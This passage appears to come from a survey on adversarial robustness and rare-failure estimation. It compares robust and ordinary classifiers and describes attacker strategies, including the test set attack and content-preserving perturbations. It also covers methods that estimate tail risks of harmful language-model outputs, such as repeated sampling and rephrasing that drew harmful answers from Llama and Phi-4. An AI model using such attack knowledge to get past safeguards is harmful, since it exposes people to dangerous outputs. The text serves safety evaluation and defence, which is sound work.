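This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on data without the spurious correlation when that correlation was moderate in the training data, or when it was strong but the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. It lowered accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly. Training on ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement.

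In their theory, Wang and colleagues perturb the data once, against an ordinary classifier, and train a second classifier on the result. Retraining on saved data in this way can produce a very different classifier from adversarial training, as it did for classifiers A and B. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns when they recomputed the perturbations at every step, but only for linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. They did not test the theory on real images, where it is hard to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes.

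## When can adversarial accuracy be read as a failure rate in use?

Adversarial accuracy equals accuracy in use if the inputs are random draws from D and an attacker perturbs every one of them exactly as in the test. If the attacker perturbs only a share p of the inputs, and the choice has nothing to do with the model or the picture, the expected accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy in use = (1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · adversarial accuracy

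Suppose a robust model's clean accuracy is c points lower than an ordinary model's, and its adversarial accuracy is g points higher. The robust model loses (1 − p)c points on natural inputs and gains pg points on perturbed ones. The loss and the gain are equal at the break-even share

p* = c / (c + g)

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 99.5% clean accuracy and, we can assume, 0% adversarial accuracy. The model that the survey names as most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% adversarial accuracy. The robust model therefore loses 5.9 points of clean accuracy (c) and gains 75.28 points of adversarial accuracy (g), so the two models make equally many errors when attackers perturb 7.3% of inputs (p*), or about one in 14. If attackers perturb fewer than that, the ordinary model makes fewer errors.

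Using the robust model's lower accuracy under a stronger attack, 73.10%, raises the break-even share only to 7.5%. The choice of ordinary model matters more. The break-even share is 2.3% against a model with 95.34% clean accuracy, the figure Bunzel uses for many of the robust designs. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. If an error on a perturbed input is ten times as serious as an error on a natural one, g is multiplied by ten and the original 7.3% falls to 0.8%.

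Goodfellow made the same comparison in his 2018 lecture for three ImageNet models: an undefended one, one trained with PGD, and one trained with adversarial logit pairing. Logit pairing adds a penalty when the network's output scores for an image and its perturbed version differ. The break-even share between the undefended model and logit pairing was about 7.1%. At every value of p, one of these two did better than the PGD model, even though the PGD model had higher clean accuracy than logit pairing and higher adversarial accuracy than the undefended model.

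Goodfellow warned that a smarter attack could change the result, and one soon did. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had reported that the method raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps instead of the released evaluation code's default of 20, and reduced the released model's accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their results came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the method may give some robustness, but much less than the original paper claimed.

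If the undefended model's adversarial accuracy was about zero, the defended model gained 27.9 points, and a break-even share of 7.1% implies that it lost about 2.1 points of clean accuracy. With the same loss but a gain of only 0.6 points, the break-even share would be about 78%.

### Attackers who choose their targets

The weighted average uses the same p for both models, but Goodfellow notes that attackers may attack a more vulnerable model more often. At p = 5%, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model above has an expected accuracy of 94.5% and the robust one 92.7%. If the ordinary model is attacked twice as often, its expected accuracy falls to 89.6% and the robust model becomes the better choice. A company therefore can't choose its next model based only on the share of attacks it observes on its current one.

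Attackers may also choose which input to perturb, so one who needs only a single success can try several images. Against a model with 75.28% adversarial accuracy, the chance that at least one of five random images can be perturbed to fool the model is 1 − 0.7528⁵, or 76%. With ten images, it is 94%.

How freely an attacker can choose depends on the setting. Goodfellow's *A Research Agenda* describes an intruder who tries to enter a guarded building by wearing glasses with a pattern designed to fool its face-recognition system, which admits only people on a list. If the intruder can test the glasses only by walking up to the guard, each failure risks arrest. The share of people who could get in with such glasses is then a useful measure, and a low share deters attempts.

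If the system is sold commercially, however, a group of attackers can buy a copy and privately test faces and glasses until they find a combination that works. They can use the same share to estimate how many people they would have to screen. A low share still helps the defender a little, because the person with the right face must also be willing and able to carry out the break-in.

### Attackers without a norm limit

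The test also limits the attacker to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations with such a limit, and in the process described five action spaces, or sets of inputs that an attacker may submit:

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can see the difference | No convincing example found |
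| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem genuine to a person | A voice command hidden in an innocent-sounding advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement, or malware that still runs |
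| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A mask or picture that unlocks a stolen phone |

The usual norm limit comes closest to describing indistinguishable perturbations, but it describes even those poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet it is usually a large change in any of the common norms. The standard example in the literature is a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The distributor of an illegal stream also has no reason to keep changes small, because viewers don't mind obvious cropping.

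A content-preserving attacker can make nearly all the changes allowed in the standard test, and many others. A model's adversarial accuracy is therefore at best an upper limit on its accuracy against such an attacker, if the attacker is equally skilled and well informed. Its actual accuracy can be far lower. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed only the background, leaving each digit and a two-pixel margin around it intact, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, which required no knowledge of the network, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

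Real attackers can also be weaker than the one in the test, who has full access to the model. A social media site might ban an account the first time it uploads a prohibited picture, which leaves an attacker little chance to experiment. So adversarial accuracy can overestimate or underestimate accuracy in use, depending on what attackers know and what they can submit.

### One error, sent repeatedly

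Even an attacker who can't perturb anything can make a model fail almost all the time. In the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong, and then submits that example again and again. If the model's error rate on natural data is r, finding the error takes 1/r attempts on average. Over m submissions, the error rate is then about

1 − 1/(rm)

A CIFAR-10 model with r = 2% is 98% accurate on independent draws from D, so an attacker sampling from D needs about 50 attempts to find the first error. If the attacker then resubmits that input for the rest of 10,000 submissions, the error rate is about 99.5%.

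Adversarial training can make this attack easier because it usually lowers clean accuracy. In the break-even example, the attack would take about 200 attempts on average against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and only 16 against the robust one. An attacker who also uses perturbations made against a substitute model would probably fool the ordinary model sooner than the robust one.

Goodfellow gives a detector of faked images as an example of a setting where the attack is realistic. Suppose the detector is 99% accurate on a large collection of real and fake pictures. Someone who wants to damage a political cause can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, see which one passes, and spread it widely. Passing the detector would make the fake more credible than if no detector existed.

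### Fewer errors or a moving target?

Gilmer and colleagues recommend reducing errors on natural and noisy data, along with the total volume of inputs on which the model errs. They argue that when we don't know what attackers want or can do, a model that errs on a larger volume of inputs should only be easier to attack. They conclude that any defence that raises ordinary test error probably makes a system less secure.

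Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in the same paper. He argued that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models. For example, the images produced by a single-step gradient attack have zero volume in the space of all images, but anyone can make them, and nearly all of them fool an undefended network.

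A year later, he argued that an attacker can succeed by repeating inputs unless the model makes no errors at all. To keep its error rate under the test set attack at 5% over 10,000 submissions, a model would have to err on only about 1 in 10,000 natural inputs. For many tasks, even the best possible classifier probably errs more often than that. Randomizing the answers doesn't solve the problem either. If the model's answers to an input follow fixed probabilities and the true label isn't the most likely answer, the model is wrong at least half the time on that input, and the attacker can keep sending it.

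Goodfellow proposes models that keep changing after deployment, so that the attacker no longer has the last move. His simplest example remembers every input and declines to classify any that it has seen before. This stops exact repeats, but it has obvious weaknesses:

- It refuses legitimate repeats, such as one email sent to many people.
- An attacker can add a little noise so that each copy looks new.
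- An attacker with a copy of the model can collect thousands of different errors in advance and send each one once.

He presents it only as proof that a changing model can do something no fixed model can, and he expects a practical defence to need other measures too, such as limits on the number of queries.

The two positions suit different settings. Reducing the error rate from 2% to 0.02% raises the average number of attempts needed to find an error from 50 to 5,000. That is a strong defence if each attempt risks arrest, or if users may make only ten queries a day, in which case finding an error takes over a year on average, but it is a weak one if attempts are free and automatic. Goodfellow's own suggestion of limiting queries works better when errors are rare, so query limits and lower error rates can also support each other.

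### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Without an attacker, the failure rate in use is the probability of failure on the inputs people send. Ordinary testing can't measure this when failures are very rare. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows 300 failures a day at a million queries a day.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate much smaller probabilities. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score. Wu and Hilton specified an input distribution D, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code, and asked how often a particular token t would get the highest score:

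P_{x ∼ D} [ M(x) = t ]

where M(x) is the model's top-scoring token after the text x. They used small models with one, two or four layers and tokens whose probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To know the right answers, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random texts. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce the rare token in most cases.

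One approach is importance sampling, which draws texts from a different distribution q that makes the rare token t more common, and then corrects for the change. Each text that produces t counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is its probability under D. Suppose only one text produces t, and its probability is 10⁻⁸ under D and 1% under q. In 1,000 draws from q it appears about ten times, and each appearance counts as 10⁻⁶. The average over all 1,000 draws is therefore about 10⁻⁸, which matches the probability of t under D. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find the input tokens that raised the score of t and made those tokens more likely under q.

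The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations just before the output on random texts and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent, so it can combine any first part with any second part, and 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the rare token, so the method doesn't need to find a text that causes the failure.

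Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero and their error measure was undefined for zero estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities.

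Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten is kept at each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, so safety auditors might prefer it.

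### Forecasting from a small test to wide use

These experiments concern single tokens from small models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies larger models whose answers vary at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test probably misses them.

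Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) = A · n^(−k)

where A and k are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and then extrapolate. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved while n grew tenfold, so the formula predicts 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000.

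The forecasting method was tested on queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Results from 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which misses other wordings of the same answer.

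Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a language model gives any harmful answer, as judged by another model. They use importance sampling again, but over answers instead of inputs. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweight those answers to match the original model. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

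Their results show how misleading it can be to judge a model by one answer per query. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they took its single most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries. For one query to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after another model rephrased the query, although the rephrasing was not designed to defeat the safeguards.

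Angell and colleagues estimated risk on a random 30% of their rephrased queries and could still use those estimates to predict how high the risk would get on unseen queries. But both groups of queries came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also assume a shared distribution, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

### How often, or whether at all?

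An adversarial search looks for any failure in a permitted set, regardless of how likely anyone is to encounter it. The estimates above measure how much probability a stated distribution gives to failures, much as probabilistic robustness does for the perturbations of one image. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can also miss common ones if it looks in the wrong place or gets stuck.

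Estimating the probability of a failure can be easier than finding one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of getting that code can be estimated as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. They also suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. Any possible failure would then have a probability above zero, although it could be far smaller than the probabilities they tested.

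A low probability under D gives some protection when the inputs change. Suppose that no input is more than K times as likely in use as it is under D. Then

P(failure in use) ≤ K · P(failure under D)

If the probability of failure under D is one in a billion and K is 1,000, the failure rate in use is at most one in a million. But an attacker who finds a failing input and sends it every time makes that input at least a billion times as likely as it was under D. The bound is then at least 100%, so a low failure probability under D no longer guarantees a low failure rate in use.
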